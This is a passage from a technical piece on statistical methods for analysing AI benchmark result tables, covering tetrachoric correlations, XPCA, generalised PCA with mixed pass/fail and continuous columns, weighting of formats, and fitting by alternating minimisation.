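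Guessing causes another difficulty, because a lucky pass does not mean the hidden score was above the threshold. *The effect of difficulty and chance success on correlations between items* (Carroll, 1945) proposed correcting the counts of passes and failures for chance before calculating the correlation. According to Hattie, the psychometrician Frederic Lord insisted that nobody should use tetrachoric correlations when guessing is possible. That would rule them out for most multiple-choice benchmarks, at least without a correction.

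The separate estimates may also be inconsistent with one another. Suppose that tasks A and B have an estimated correlation of 0.9, B and C also 0.9, and A and C 0. No three variables can have these correlations, because if A and C are both so strongly correlated with B, they must also be correlated with each other. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.27, 1 and −0.27. An eigenvalue is the variance of a component, so it cannot be negative, and the loadings for the third component would be imaginary because they are multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. Hattie notes that tetrachoric matrices from real samples often have this defect.

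#### Confidence judgements from 20 language models

Moran and Whiting (2026) encountered several of these problems with language-model data in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models to answer yes or no to whether they could answer each question on six benchmarks, to find out whether models know their own abilities or merely share a general sense of which questions are hard. The columns of their table are models and the rows are questions, so a model's share of yes answers takes the place of a pass rate. They rejected ordinary PCA because two models that agree completely about which questions are hard can have a low correlation if one says yes more readily.

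They used tetrachoric correlations instead. On SQuAD, which they turned into a test of general knowledge by removing the reading passages, the first factor accounted for 55% of the variance and the second for 29%. On MMLU-Pro the figures were 48% and 17%. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled every model's answers across the questions 100 times, which preserves each model's share of yes answers but removes agreement between models. On both benchmarks, only the first eigenvalue was well above those from the shuffled data.

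But the loadings still depended strongly on how often a model said yes. Moran and Whiting plotted each model's loading on the first factor against its response threshold, calculated from its share of yes answers, and the points followed a parabola. Loadings were highest for models that said yes about half the time and fell towards both extremes. On SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, a set of legal questions, the parabola explained 63% to 95% of the variation in loadings. Models that nearly always gave the same answer therefore seemed only weakly related to the shared factor. Moran and Whiting warn that the variance missing from the first factor moves into the second, so the data appear to have more dimensions than they do.

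One explanation for the parabola is that extreme columns carry little information. That seems incomplete, because it should make their loadings more scattered, not consistently lower. A few arbitrary yes answers could lower the loadings, because they would make up a large share of the yes answers from a model that rarely answers yes.

On SciCode (scientific programming) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), the tetrachoric matrix had substantial negative eigenvalues, so it was not a valid correlation matrix. Moran and Whiting take this as evidence that the hidden scores are not normally distributed, and treat their factor results for the mathematics and programming benchmarks as exploratory. Sampling error may have contributed too, because each correlation is estimated separately.

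Questions near floor and ceiling, which nearly every model found hard or easy, also accounted for most of the apparent agreement between the models' confidence and their performance. Each SQuAD question had one score on the main factor in the models' confidence and another on the main factor in their results. The correlation between the two scores was 0.59 across all questions, but 0.23 across those where 10% to 90% of models said yes and 10% to 90% answered correctly.

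### XPCA: hidden normal scores for the whole table

*XPCA* (Anderson-Bergman, Kolda and Kincher-Winoto, 2018) also assumes hidden normal scores, but fits them to the whole table at once, so there are no separately estimated correlations that could be inconsistent with one another. It uses a Gaussian copula, a model that separates the relationships between columns from the shape of each column's distribution. It models the hidden scores as a low-rank table plus Gaussian noise, then converts each column's hidden scores into observed results through that column's own distribution. The analyst estimates this distribution from the ranks of the observed values, so does not have to specify its form.

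An earlier copula method called COCA replaces each entry with the normal value for its rank and then applies PCA. This works for continuous columns, but in a pass/fail column all passes receive one number and all failures another, so the correlations between such columns do not change. XPCA treats an entry as an interval of possible hidden scores. If 90% of systems pass a task, a failure means a hidden score below −1.28 and a pass means one above it. The likelihood of the entry is the probability of its interval,

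$$\Phi\left(\frac{r-\theta}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\ell-\theta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\ell$ and $r$ are the ends of the interval, $\theta$ is the low-rank value for that cell and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, a system with $\theta=-1$ would pass this task with probability 0.71. In a continuous column the intervals become very narrow as the number of rows grows, and the fit approaches least squares on the rank-transformed scores. One formula therefore covers both kinds of column.

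Anderson-Bergman and colleagues tested this on simulated tables, from 50 × 50 to 800 × 800, with three factors accounting for 75% of the variance in the latent scores. The researchers hid half the entries, measured how well each method recovered the data, and repeated every test eight times. XPCA had much lower error than PCA or COCA when half the columns were binary and half Gaussian, but ordinary PCA was best when all the columns were Gaussian. The result for mixed tables is encouraging but not surprising, since the simulated data came from the model that XPCA assumes. The test also measured how accurately each method predicted entries, not whether it found the right factors.

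Their basketball data give some idea of how XPCA behaves on real tables. The table had 476 players and 40 columns, including two binary ones for whether a player had ever been voted most valuable player or best defensive player. XPCA's lowest error on held-out entries was 0.316, compared with 0.330 for COCA and 0.341 for PCA. The difference in loadings was larger. On a component related to size and defensive play, the defensive award had a loading of 0.331 in XPCA, but only 0.077 in PCA and 0.078 in COCA. A rare award resembles a task that few AI systems pass, so XPCA may be better at linking hard tasks to the rest of a table. However, only five players had won the defensive award, so its loading is not very secure.

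XPCA can take ten times as long as PCA, and it assumes the same noise level for every column. It also estimates each column's distribution from the observed entries alone, so if only newer and stronger AI models have attempted a benchmark, XPCA will set the threshold too low. A statistical model that gives each pass/fail column a Bernoulli distribution can avoid this by estimating the intercept together with the factors.

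### When ordinary PCA is good enough

Ordinary PCA is usually adequate for benchmark averages over many questions, when few values are close to 0 or 1. It can also work for pass/fail columns if the chance of passing each task does not vary too much between systems. When that chance stays between 27% and 73%, a straight line in log-odds is always within 0.02 of the true probability, so there is almost no curvature to create a factor. Many tasks do not meet this condition, because weak systems nearly always fail them and strong systems nearly always pass. Tasks with pass rates below 0.1 or above 0.9, which Arai picks out when plotting correlations, need particular care.

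Ordinary PCA is less of a problem for an analyst who only wants an overall ranking. In the ten-system example, the first component ranks the systems correctly, and the error lies in interpreting the second. Anderson-Bergman and colleagues found something similar in 9,044 votes by 271 US senators. They concede that PCA would suffice if one component were enough, but with more components its predictions of held-out votes became worse than using the average for each vote.

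Switching to a likelihood for binary data does not guarantee a large improvement. Landgraf and Lee compared methods on a table showing which of 584 mostly rare conditions each of 1,000 intensive-care patients was diagnosed with. They measured fit by deviance, a likelihood-based counterpart of squared error. Their own logistic PCA fitted clearly better than ordinary PCA with the same number of parameters. The older form of logistic PCA, which estimates separate factor scores for each patient, was not much better than ordinary PCA when both had few parameters.

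If PCA produces a second component, a plot of its scores against those of the first can show whether curvature is responsible. In the ten-system example, the plot is an upside-down U. Bond's article also describes a stronger check, in which the analyst fits a one-factor IRT model to the real results, uses it to simulate a new table, and runs the same factor analysis on both tables. The simulated systems differ in only one ability, so any further factor in their results is an artefact of the method or of chance. If the second factor in the real data is no larger than the one in the simulated data, the analyst has no good reason to interpret it as another capability.

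## Choosing a distribution for each column and balancing the formats

Generalised PCA leaves every result in its original format and connects the formats through the systems' factor scores. The natural parameter $\theta_{ij}$ is still the column's intercept plus its loadings times the system's factor scores, so one set of scores has to account for both a system's bug repairs and its question-answering accuracy. If column $j$ has distribution $P_j$ with dispersion $\phi_j$, and $\Omega$ is the set of cells that contain a result, the log-likelihood of the table is

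$$\ell=\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}\log P_j(y_{ij}\mid\theta_{ij},\phi_j).$$

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) write out this sum for the exponential family in *Flexible Principal Component Analysis for Exponential Family Distributions*. Each term is $\{y_{ij}\theta_{ij}-G_j(\theta_{ij})\}/\phi_j$ plus a part that does not depend on the factors, and pass/fail columns have $\phi_j=1$.

System B in the invented table at the start repaired the bug and had a summary rating of 0.60. Suppose the fit gives B log-odds of 1 on the repair and an expected rating of 0.65, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. The repair contributes $\log 0.73=-0.31$ to the sum and the rating contributes 1.26, which is positive because a probability density can exceed 1. Recording ratings from 0 to 100 would lower the rating's contribution by $\log 100=4.61$ whatever the factor scores are, so the fit would not change. A column's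 influence therefore depends on how quickly its contribution changes as the factor scores change, not on the size of the contribution.

### From likelihoods to loss functions

Collins and colleagues show that the negative log-likelihood of an entry is a Bregman distance plus a constant. To picture a Bregman distance, draw a convex curve $F$ and its tangent at the expected score $q$. The distance from the observed score $y$ to $q$ is the height of the curve above the tangent at $y$:

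$$B_F(y\,\|\,q)=F(y)-F(q)-F'(q)(y-q).$$

For a Gaussian entry with unit variance, $F(y)=y^2/2$ and the Bregman distance is half the squared error. For a pass/fail entry, $F(y)=y\log y+(1-y)\log(1-y)$, and the distance from a pass to a predicted probability $q$ is $-\log q$. This distance is 0.11 when $q=0.9$ and 2.30 when $q=0.1$, and it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 0, whereas half the squared error could never exceed 0.5. The entry's deviance is twice its Bregman distance.

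Collins and colleagues note that different columns can have different distributions, but for simplicity they develop the method for one distribution at a time. Their Gaussian has a fixed variance of 1, so in a mixed table the accuracies would have almost no influence on the fit. An accuracy that is 0.15 from its expected value adds only 0.011 to the loss, while a pass with a predicted probability of one half adds 0.69.

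Udell, Horn and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Low Rank Models*, start from the losses instead of the distributions. They minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}L_j(\theta_{ij},y_{ij})+\text{penalties on the factor scores and loadings},$$

where $L_j$ can be any loss that suits the column. The logistic loss is the Bernoulli negative log-likelihood, so this framework includes exponential-family PCA. It also includes losses with no exponential-family distribution behind them. Huber loss is quadratic for small errors but only linear for large ones, so one broken evaluation run cannot dominate a column. The ordinal hinge loss suits ratings from 1 to 10, because the penalty grows with the number of levels between the prediction and the rating. This freedom has a price, since a loss without a likelihood gives the analyst no dispersion to estimate and no deviance for comparing models.

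### Single and repeated attempts

A Bernoulli distribution is the natural choice for a single attempt, and its main assumption is that the log-odds of passing are linear in the factor scores. To check this, the analyst can group cells by predicted probability and compare each group's prediction with its actual pass rate. If 20% of the cells with a predicted probability of 0.05 are passes, the logistic curve has the wrong shape, possibly because of guessing.

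The binomial likelihood for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts in a cell are independent and have the same chance of success. Attempts that share a prompt or a faulty test environment tend to succeed or fail together. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of 0.1, the number of successes in ten attempts has 1.9 times the binomial variance. The analyst can detect this extra variance by dividing each squared residual by its binomial variance and checking whether the average is well above 1.

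A random effect shared by related results can deal with the problem. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a benchmark of 48 tasks in which AI agents mostly try to beat code released with computer science papers. Each run produces pass/fail results on metrics such as latency and accuracy, along with a continuous margin over the human code. The model adds a random run effect to the agent's ability, and all results from the run share it. The estimated standard deviation of this effect is 2.04 units of log-odds, so a run one standard deviation better than average would raise a 50% chance of success to 88% on every metric. Treating the metrics as independent would have counted one lucky run several times.

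### Scores between 0 and 1

Accuracies, partial credit and token probabilities allow more choice of distribution. A Gaussian on the raw scale assumes that the expected score is linear in the factors and that the noise variance is constant. These assumptions are reasonable for scores well away from 0 and 1. For scores closer to those limits, the model produces predictions above 1 and residuals that curve near the ceiling, and this curvature can create a spurious factor.

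*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits a logistic curve to benchmark averages by least squares. The curve keeps the expected score within range, but least squares is equivalent to assuming Gaussian noise of constant size around it, so an error of 0.02 is penalised equally at accuracies of 0.50 and 0.97.

Another option is to assume Gaussian noise on the log-odds scale. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses this model to estimate the capability of 782 AI models from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. The estimated noise has a standard deviation of 0.449. Because the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, Zhu moves the 89 scores with these values inward by 0.001, so a perfect score has log-odds of 6.9. An adjustment of 0.01 would have given 4.6, which is about five noise standard deviations lower. Refitting with a different adjustment would show whether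 the loadings depend on this choice.

The beta distribution takes only values between 0 and 1, and its variance shrinks as the mean approaches either end. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use it for token probabilities and for success rates over repeated samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, the beta model estimated question parameters reliably from as few as two systems, while pass/fail data required 30 to 60 times as many. But the noise in the simulated probabilities had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which makes its variance 1/2,500 of that of a pass/fail result with a 50% chance of passing. Real scores are unlikely to follow a shared factor this closely, so the advantage should be smaller.

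Beta models also have trouble with exact zeros and ones, where the density is often zero or infinite. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, note that these scores need either an ad hoc adjustment or an extended model. Zhu's attempt to fit a beta model failed for a related reason. Scores on 86% of the benchmarks lay on coarse grids, with several models tied at the same value. The likelihood had no maximum because it kept rising as the distribution narrowed around scores that the curve could match almost exactly.

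For graded metrics in summarisation, translation and similar tasks, Balkır and colleagues use a normal distribution with variance $k\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the expected score. If $k=1$, a score has the same variance as a pass/fail result. They estimate $k$ by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the sum of $\mu(1-\mu)$, and find values below 0.5 for eight of nine combinations of dataset and metric. In those eight, a graded score therefore provides more information than two pass/fail results with the same expected value. Estimating $k$ separately is sensible because maximising the full normal likelihood could fail in the same way as the beta model. As $\mu$ approaches 1, the variance approaches zero and the density of a perfect score grows without limit.

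Fractional quasi-likelihood avoids specifying the noise distribution. It puts a fractional score directly into the Bernoulli formula, $y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$. The slope of this formula with respect to the log-odds is $y-p$, which averages zero whenever $p$ is the correct expected score. The method therefore needs only the mean to be right, even though the formula isn't a probability distribution for a score such as 0.7. Scores of zero and one require no adjustment. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* uses this method to combine token probabilities with pass/fail answers. However, a precise score gets no more weight than a single attempt unless the analyst divides its term by a dispersion such as $k$.

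Even the mean can be wrong when formats differ. If a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the correct option and always picks the most likely option, its expected pass/fail result is 1, not 0.7. With a shared curve, its residuals would tend to be negative in one format and positive in the other.

A Gaussian distribution with the identity link can model scores with no natural limits, such as CoffeeBench's net income. Scores that are positive and skewed can be log-transformed first. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style ratings out of its capabilities index because the index's model needs scores between 0 and 1, but a mixed likelihood could include them as Gaussian columns.

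The choice of distribution also determines how much influence scores near the ceiling have. If a score has expected value $p$ and variance $v$, its Fisher information about the log-odds is approximately $\{p(1-p)\}^2/v$. The table compares three noise models that have the same variance at an accuracy of 0.50.

| Noise model | Information at 0.50 | At 0.80 | At 0.95 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
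| Constant on the log-odds scale (standard deviation 0.2) | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Binomial, 100 attempts | 25 | 16 | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Constant on the raw scale, around a logistic curve (standard deviation 0.05) | 25 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.99 carries over 600 times as much information if we assume constant noise on the log-odds scale as it does if we assume constant noise on the raw scale. A difference between 98% and 99% could therefore shape a factor in the log-odds fit but have almost no effect in the raw-scale fit. For averages over many questions, the binomial pattern seems the best default because it follows from how sampling error arises.

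### Guessing floors

If blind guessing succeeds 25% of the time, a system's log-odds of passing cannot fall much below −1.10. A Bernoulli column without a floor can fit this only by flattening its curve, which lowers the loading, or by using another factor. The problem is visible when the weakest systems' pass rate levels off near 25% but the model predicts much less.

The three-parameter IRT model has the curve

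$$P(y=1)=c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\theta}},$$

where $c$ is the floor. With $c=0.25$ and $\theta=-2$, the chance of passing is 0.34 instead of 0.12. The information about $\theta$ falls from 0.105 to 0.028, because a pass may be only a lucky guess. Difficult multiple-choice questions therefore reveal little about weak systems, and a fit without a floor exaggerates how much they reveal.

Benchmark averages also have floors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the three-parameter curve to whole subtask scores, with the logarithm of model size in place of ability. A simpler correction subtracts 0.25 from an accuracy and divides by 0.75, but a guessing system often scores slightly below 25% through sampling error alone, which makes the corrected score negative. Keeping the number of correct answers and building the floor into the curve avoids this. Ho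 and colleagues mention a similar problem at the top of the scale, where errors in a benchmark can keep the highest achievable score below 100%.

One divided by the number of options is a reasonable starting value for $c$. Estimating $c$ separately for each question requires results from many weak systems, which recent evaluations often lack.

### How much a cell counts

The main difficulty specific to mixed data is that one continuous cell can outweigh many pass/fail cells. A pass/fail cell carries $p(1-p)$ of information about its log-odds, which is at most 0.25, when $p=0.5$. A continuous cell with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 on the log-odds scale carries $1/0.2^2=25$, as much as 100 pass/fail cells at that maximum. An average score of 50% over 500 tasks carries $500\times0.25=125$ if sampling error is the only noise. Multiplying each figure by the squared loading gives the cell's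 information about a factor score.

Suppose a table has 50 pass/fail tasks and five benchmark averages, each over 500 tasks, and every column has a loading of 1. The pass/fail tasks supply at most 12.5 units of information about each system, while the averages supply up to 625. The factor would then be almost entirely a summary of the five benchmarks.

This imbalance would be correct, since the averages summarise 2,500 tasks, if sampling error were the only reason an average departs from the value the factors predict. But benchmarks usually also have their own peculiarities, such as an unusual answer format or questions that some developers trained on, and Zhu's results suggest that these matter a great deal. Sampling error in an average over 500 tasks at 50% has a standard deviation of 0.09 on the log-odds scale, while Zhu's estimate for all departures from a single factor is 0.449, five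 times as large. With that much noise, an average carries about 5 units instead of 125. The five averages would then supply 25 units, only twice as much as the 50 pass/fail tasks.

Continuous results can also be less informative than pass/fail results. In Mang and colleagues' model, the expected margin over the human code rises by 0.597 for each unit of an agent's ability, and the noise around it has a standard deviation of 2.323. A margin therefore carries $(0.597/2.323)^2=0.066$ units of information about the agent's performance on that run, roughly a quarter of the maximum for a pass/fail result. Margins are still useful for very hard tasks, because a pass/fail result carries less than 0.066 units when the chance of passing is below about 7%. On 16 of the 48 tasks, no agent passed, but the margins can indicate which agents came closest.

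### Estimated dispersions, standardised losses and block weights

The most direct way to balance the formats is to estimate each continuous column's dispersion along with the factors. A column that the factors explain well then gets a small dispersion and a large weight, while a column with a lot of unexplained variation gets a small weight. Zhang and colleagues describe a Gaussian model with a separate dispersion for each column as equivalent to PCA on standardised columns. This holds only if the dispersions are fixed in advance at the columns' total variances, because estimated dispersions depend on how well the factors fit.

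That dependence can make the fit collapse. If the factor scores are fixed unknowns, one factor can copy a continuous column. The column's residuals are then zero, and the likelihood grows without limit as its dispersion approaches zero, however badly the factor fits the other columns. Zhu encountered this collapse on benchmarks with as few as five scores, and so used one noise level for all 64 benchmarks. Sharing a dispersion prevents the collapse, but gives a noisy benchmark as much weight per cell as a precise one. Setting a minimum dispersion is a compromise. Repeated runs can help to choose the minimum, but the true dispersion is usually higher because they measure only the variation between runs and miss the benchmark's own peculiarities.

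Udell and colleagues propose standardised losses, which need no estimate of the noise. For each column, the analyst finds the constant $\mu_j$ that gives the smallest total loss and then divides the column's loss by

$$\sigma_j^2=\frac{1}{n_j-1}\sum_i L_j(\mu_j,y_{ij}),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of results in the column. For squared error, $\mu_j$ is the mean and $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance, so this extends ordinary standardisation to other losses. As *The low-rank hurdle model* (2017) points out, every column then contributes $n_j-1$ to the total loss before any factor enters the model.

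In the invented table, fitting each column with its best constant leaves unscaled losses of 2.77 and 2.25 for the two pass/fail columns, but only 0.10 and 0.08 for the two continuous ones. The pass/fail columns therefore account for 97% of the loss that factors could reduce. After standardisation, each column starts with a loss of 3.

Standardisation gives every column the same starting loss, even when some columns are less informative than others. If only one system in 100 passes a task, the best constant prediction has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a task that half the systems pass. Standardisation therefore gives the rarely passed task 12 times as much weight per unit of loss, although its column contains only one pass. A column of pure noise also gets the same starting loss as an accurate one. Standardised losses seem better suited to tables without extreme pass rates,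 or to checking another method.

A simulation by Udell and colleagues shows that when columns share a limited number of factors, fitting some columns better can make others fit worse. They generated tables with 100 rows and ten underlying factors, with 40 numerical, 30 binary and 30 ordinal columns. They then compared a fit that used a suitable loss for each type with one that used squared error throughout. On average over 100 tables, the suitable losses reduced the error rate from 2.1% to 0.7% in the binary columns and from 6.2% to 5.3% in the ordinal ones. Mean squared error in the numerical columns rose from 0.0076 to 0.0224, which was still only about 0.2% of those columns' variance. When they hid a block containing half the binary and ordinal entries and a few numerical ones, the fit with suitable losses predicted the missing values better in all three formats.

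Equal block weights go further by giving each format the same total influence. In the example with 50 pass/fail tasks and five averages, where the information was 12.5 and 625 respectively, the analyst could multiply the pass/fail terms by 50. This treats every attempt as if it had been repeated 50 times with the same result, so standard errors based on those terms would be about seven times too small. Dividing the averages' terms by 50 is safer because it treats each average over 500 tasks as an average over ten, which adds no artificial data.

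The choice of block weights depends on what the analyst wants the factors to represent, which the data cannot determine. Format seems a poor basis for the weights, since a coding task and a mathematics task can both be pass/fail but require different abilities. Weighting by subject is easier to justify if the analyst wants each subject to have equal influence. Under any scheme, refitting with the continuous terms at half and at double their weight is worthwhile, because a factor that appears at only one setting probably depends more on the weights than on the systems.

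### Splitting a benchmark in two

The analyst can also change a benchmark's weight by accident when deciding what counts as a column. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and the model treats its average as one Gaussian score with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The average carries $1/\sigma^2$ units of information about the log-odds. If the publisher releases the same questions as two benchmarks of 250, and the model gives each average the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, the two averages together carry $2/\sigma^2$. This doubles the weight of the original benchmark even though the data contain no new answers.

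Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own model, which is the basis of Epoch AI's capabilities index. They used averages because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks. Epoch AI says its index gives more weight to benchmarks with more signal, but this does not solve the problem, because each half of a split benchmark would have about the same signal as the whole.

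Counts remove the doubling when sampling error is the only noise. If a system answers $s_1$ of $n_1$ questions correctly in one half and $s_2$ of $n_2$ in the other, and both halves have the same natural parameter, the binomial log-likelihoods add up to

$$(s_1+s_2)\theta-(n_1+n_2)\log(1+e^\theta).$$

This is exactly the log-likelihood for the undivided benchmark. At 50%, each half carries 62.5 units of information and the whole carries 125.

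Sample sizes are not enough, however, if both halves share the benchmark's peculiarities. Suppose these add noise with a standard deviation of 0.449 on the log-odds scale. The undivided average then carries 4.8 units of information, and each half carries 4.6. A model that treats the halves' noise as independent therefore counts 9.2 units, almost double what the undivided average carries. A random effect shared by both halves, like the run effect in *FrontierCS 2*, prevents this. Without one, the analyst should keep the benchmark in one column.

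## Fitting the model

For ordinary PCA on a complete table, the singular value decomposition gives the best scores and loadings in one calculation. Generalised PCA has no equivalent formula for tables with pass/fail columns or empty cells, so the analyst has to start from a rough guess and improve it step by step until the log-likelihood stops rising.

### Alternating minimisation

The usual method is alternating minimisation, which improves the factor scores and the column parameters in turn. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, trace it to Allan Birnbaum's 1968 work on IRT. The steps are:

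1. Choose starting values for the loadings and intercepts.
2. Hold these fixed and update each system's factor scores.
3. Hold the factor scores fixed and update each column's loadings and intercept, and the dispersion if the column is continuous.
4. Normalise each factor to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If its scores have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, replace $f$ with $(f-m)/s$ and $a$ with $as$, and add $am$ to the intercept. The natural parameters stay the same.
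5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the log-likelihood barely changes.
6. Run the whole procedure again from several other starting points and keep the best fit.

Step 2 fits a regression for each system, with the loadings as predictors, the system's results as outcomes, and its factor scores as the unknown coefficients. Step 3 fits a regression for each column, with the factor scores as predictors, using logistic regression for pass/fail columns and least squares for Gaussian ones. Both steps leave empty cells out of the sums.

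This example shows one update of a system's single factor score, which starts at 0. The system passed one task, failed another and scored 0.8 on a continuous column with variance 0.25. The starting score and all intercepts are 0, so the expected result is 0.5 for both tasks and 0 for the continuous column. Each entry adds its loading times (result − expected result) / dispersion to the gradient, the slope of the log-likelihood. As before, an entry's information is its squared loading, multiplied by $p(1-p)$ for a task or divided by the variance for a continuous entry.

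| Entry | Loading | Gradient | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task passed | 1 | 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Task failed | 2 | 2 × (0 − 0.5) = −1 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |
| Continuous score of 0.8 | 1 | (0.8 − 0) / 0.25 = 3.2 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 |
| Total | | 2.7 | 5.25 |

The first step is the gradient divided by the information, 2.7 / 5.25 = 0.514. A second step moves the factor score to 0.523, where the gradient is almost zero. The two tasks alone would have given a first step of −0.4, but the continuous entry supplies 76% of the information and makes the step positive.

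Steps of this kind, called Newton steps, can overshoot when the starting point is poor. Suppose a system has passed one task and failed another, both with loading 1 and intercept 0. The best score is 0, but a Newton step from 3 goes to −7, and the next one goes to about 550. One remedy is to halve the step until the log-likelihood improves. Another, called majorisation, is to replace $p(1-p)$ with its largest possible value, 0.25. The step from 3 then goes to 1.19, and the log-likelihood never falls. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* uses majorisation to fit a one-factor model to the results of 2,211 language models on up to 12,032 questions, 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative tested. Schein, Saul and Ungar (2003), in *A Generalized Linear Model for Principal Component Analysis of Binary Data*, had already derived simple formulas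 for binary tables that improve the likelihood at every update.

### Why several starts are necessary

Each half of the cycle is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also the global minimum for that half. The loss for a cell is a convex function of its natural parameter, and with the loadings fixed, the natural parameter is a linear function of the factor scores. The same holds with the roles reversed. But when both are unknown, the natural parameter contains their product, and the problem is no longer convex. For a passed task with intercept 0, the loss is 0.018 when the score and loading are both 2 or both −2, but 0.693 at the midpoint, where both are 0. A convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. *The low-rank hurdle model* calls such a problem biconvex.

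The search also gets stuck if all the scores and loadings start at the midpoint, 0, because the slope is then zero for both updates. In the example worked by hand, the system could start at 0 only because its loadings were not 0.

Reversing the signs of a factor's scores and loadings doesn't change the fit, but the search can also end at a solution that fits worse. This can happen with just two systems, A and B, and two continuous benchmarks, using one factor and no intercepts. In one example, A's result on benchmark 1 and B's on benchmark 2 are both 1.0, with variance 0.1, and the other two results are both 0.1, with variance 1. The best fit gives every cell an expected score of 0.92, with a precision-weighted squared error of 1.47. But the search can also end with expected scores of 0.90 in the two low-variance cells and −0.90 in the other two. The error is then 2.20, and updating only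 the scores or only the loadings can't reduce it. Udell and colleagues warn that finding the best solution can be computationally hard in general.

A good starting point reduces this risk. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes a way to get one for pass/fail tables. The analyst applies a singular value decomposition to the zeros and ones, discards the small components, and treats the result as rough probabilities of passing. The analyst then moves these away from 0 and 1, converts them to log-odds, and decomposes them again to get scores and loadings. This needs no iteration, but it is too inaccurate for the final fit. With two factors, making the table 16 times larger in both directions only halves the guaranteed upper limit on the squared error of the loadings, while the limit for a bounded form of the full fit falls by a factor of 16.

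I expect one such start and perhaps ten random ones to be enough for most evaluation tables. If two runs reach the same log-likelihood with different loadings, the analyst should compare their natural parameters, which can be identical even when the factor axes differ. Progress near the end can also be very slow because the joint log-likelihood is almost flat in some directions. Cui and Xu (2026) show in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* that this can happen when factors are correlated, even after the analyst has fixed the axes.

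### Separation and how to prevent it

If a system passes all ten tasks it attempts, each with loading 1 and intercept 0, its log-likelihood is $-10\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is −1.27 at $f=2$, −0.07 at $f=5$ and −0.0005 at $f=10$. Raising $f$ always improves the fit, so no finite best estimate exists, a problem called separation. Software will still report an estimate, but its value depends on when the search stopped.

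Columns have the same problem. If every system passes a task, the task's intercept goes to infinity. If a combination of the factor scores perfectly separates the systems that passed from those that failed, its loadings do too. Separation is a serious concern in tables with few systems, and extra factors make it more likely. With 12 systems and five factors, it occurs for half of the 4,096 possible pass/fail columns, unless the factor scores line up in some special way.

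Continuous columns can keep the estimates finite. If the system with ten passes also has the continuous score from the earlier example (0.8, with loading 1 and variance 0.25), its estimate is about 1.3, because a much higher value would fit the continuous score poorly. With several factors, a continuous column constrains the estimate only along the directions on which it loads.

The most common remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss. A penalty of $f^2/2$ on a factor score is equivalent to a standard normal prior, up to a constant. In the hand-worked update, it adds 1 to the information and leaves the gradient unchanged at $f=0$, so the step shrinks from 0.514 to 2.7 / 6.25 = 0.432. For the system with a perfect record, the estimate is 1.63 after ten tasks and 3.36 after 100, so more evidence of ability still raises the score.

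Penalising only the factor scores does not work when the loadings are free. Dividing all the scores by 10 and multiplying all the loadings by 10 leaves the fit unchanged but cuts the penalty by 99%, and the search would keep rescaling this way, shrinking the penalty towards zero. The analyst should either hold the standard deviation of the scores at 1 and penalise the loadings, or penalise both. If both are penalised, the rescaling in step 4 changes the total penalty, so it should wait until the search has finished.

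Chen and colleagues instead limit the size of the parameters. By default, with $K$ factors, neither $\sqrt{1+\|f_i\|^2}$ for any system nor the length of any column's vector of loadings and intercept can exceed $5\sqrt{K}$. After every update, the algorithm shrinks any vector that is too long back to the limit. This guarantees that a solution exists, but it regularises only weakly. With one factor, the bound still allows log-odds of up to 25, and a system with a perfect record gets a factor score of 4.9 whether it attempted ten tasks or 100. A penalty or prior therefore seems better for comparing strong systems.

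### Joint and marginal likelihood

The alternating minimisation described here maximises the joint likelihood. Each new system adds unknowns, so if the number of columns stays fixed, the estimated loadings and intercepts may not converge to their true values however many systems are added.

An example with two tasks shows why. Suppose both have loading 1 and their difficulties are −0.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1. Systems that pass both or neither get infinite scores and provide no information about the gap. Among systems that pass exactly one task, 73% pass the easier one. The joint fit places all these systems midway between the two estimated difficulties, so the estimated gap must give them a 73% chance of passing the easier task. The easier task must therefore be 1 below the midpoint, which makes the estimated gap 2, twice the true value, however many systems are tested. In this simple model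 the gap is inflated by a factor of roughly $J/(J-1)$ for $J$ tasks, so with 40 tasks the estimate is less than 3% too large.

Chen and colleagues prove that the bounded joint estimate is consistent if the numbers of rows and columns both grow. That is, the average squared error of the loadings tends to zero, up to a rotation of the factors. The result also holds when cells are missing completely at random, if at least $(N+J)\log(NJ)$ cells are observed for $N$ systems and $J$ columns. This condition is a rough guide to scale, not a sharp cut-off. A table of 100 systems by 40 columns would need about 29% of its cells, and one of 50 by 5,000 about 25%. Lin and Lin's table of developer-reported scores has about 5,400 filled cells, almost exactly the number the formula requires.

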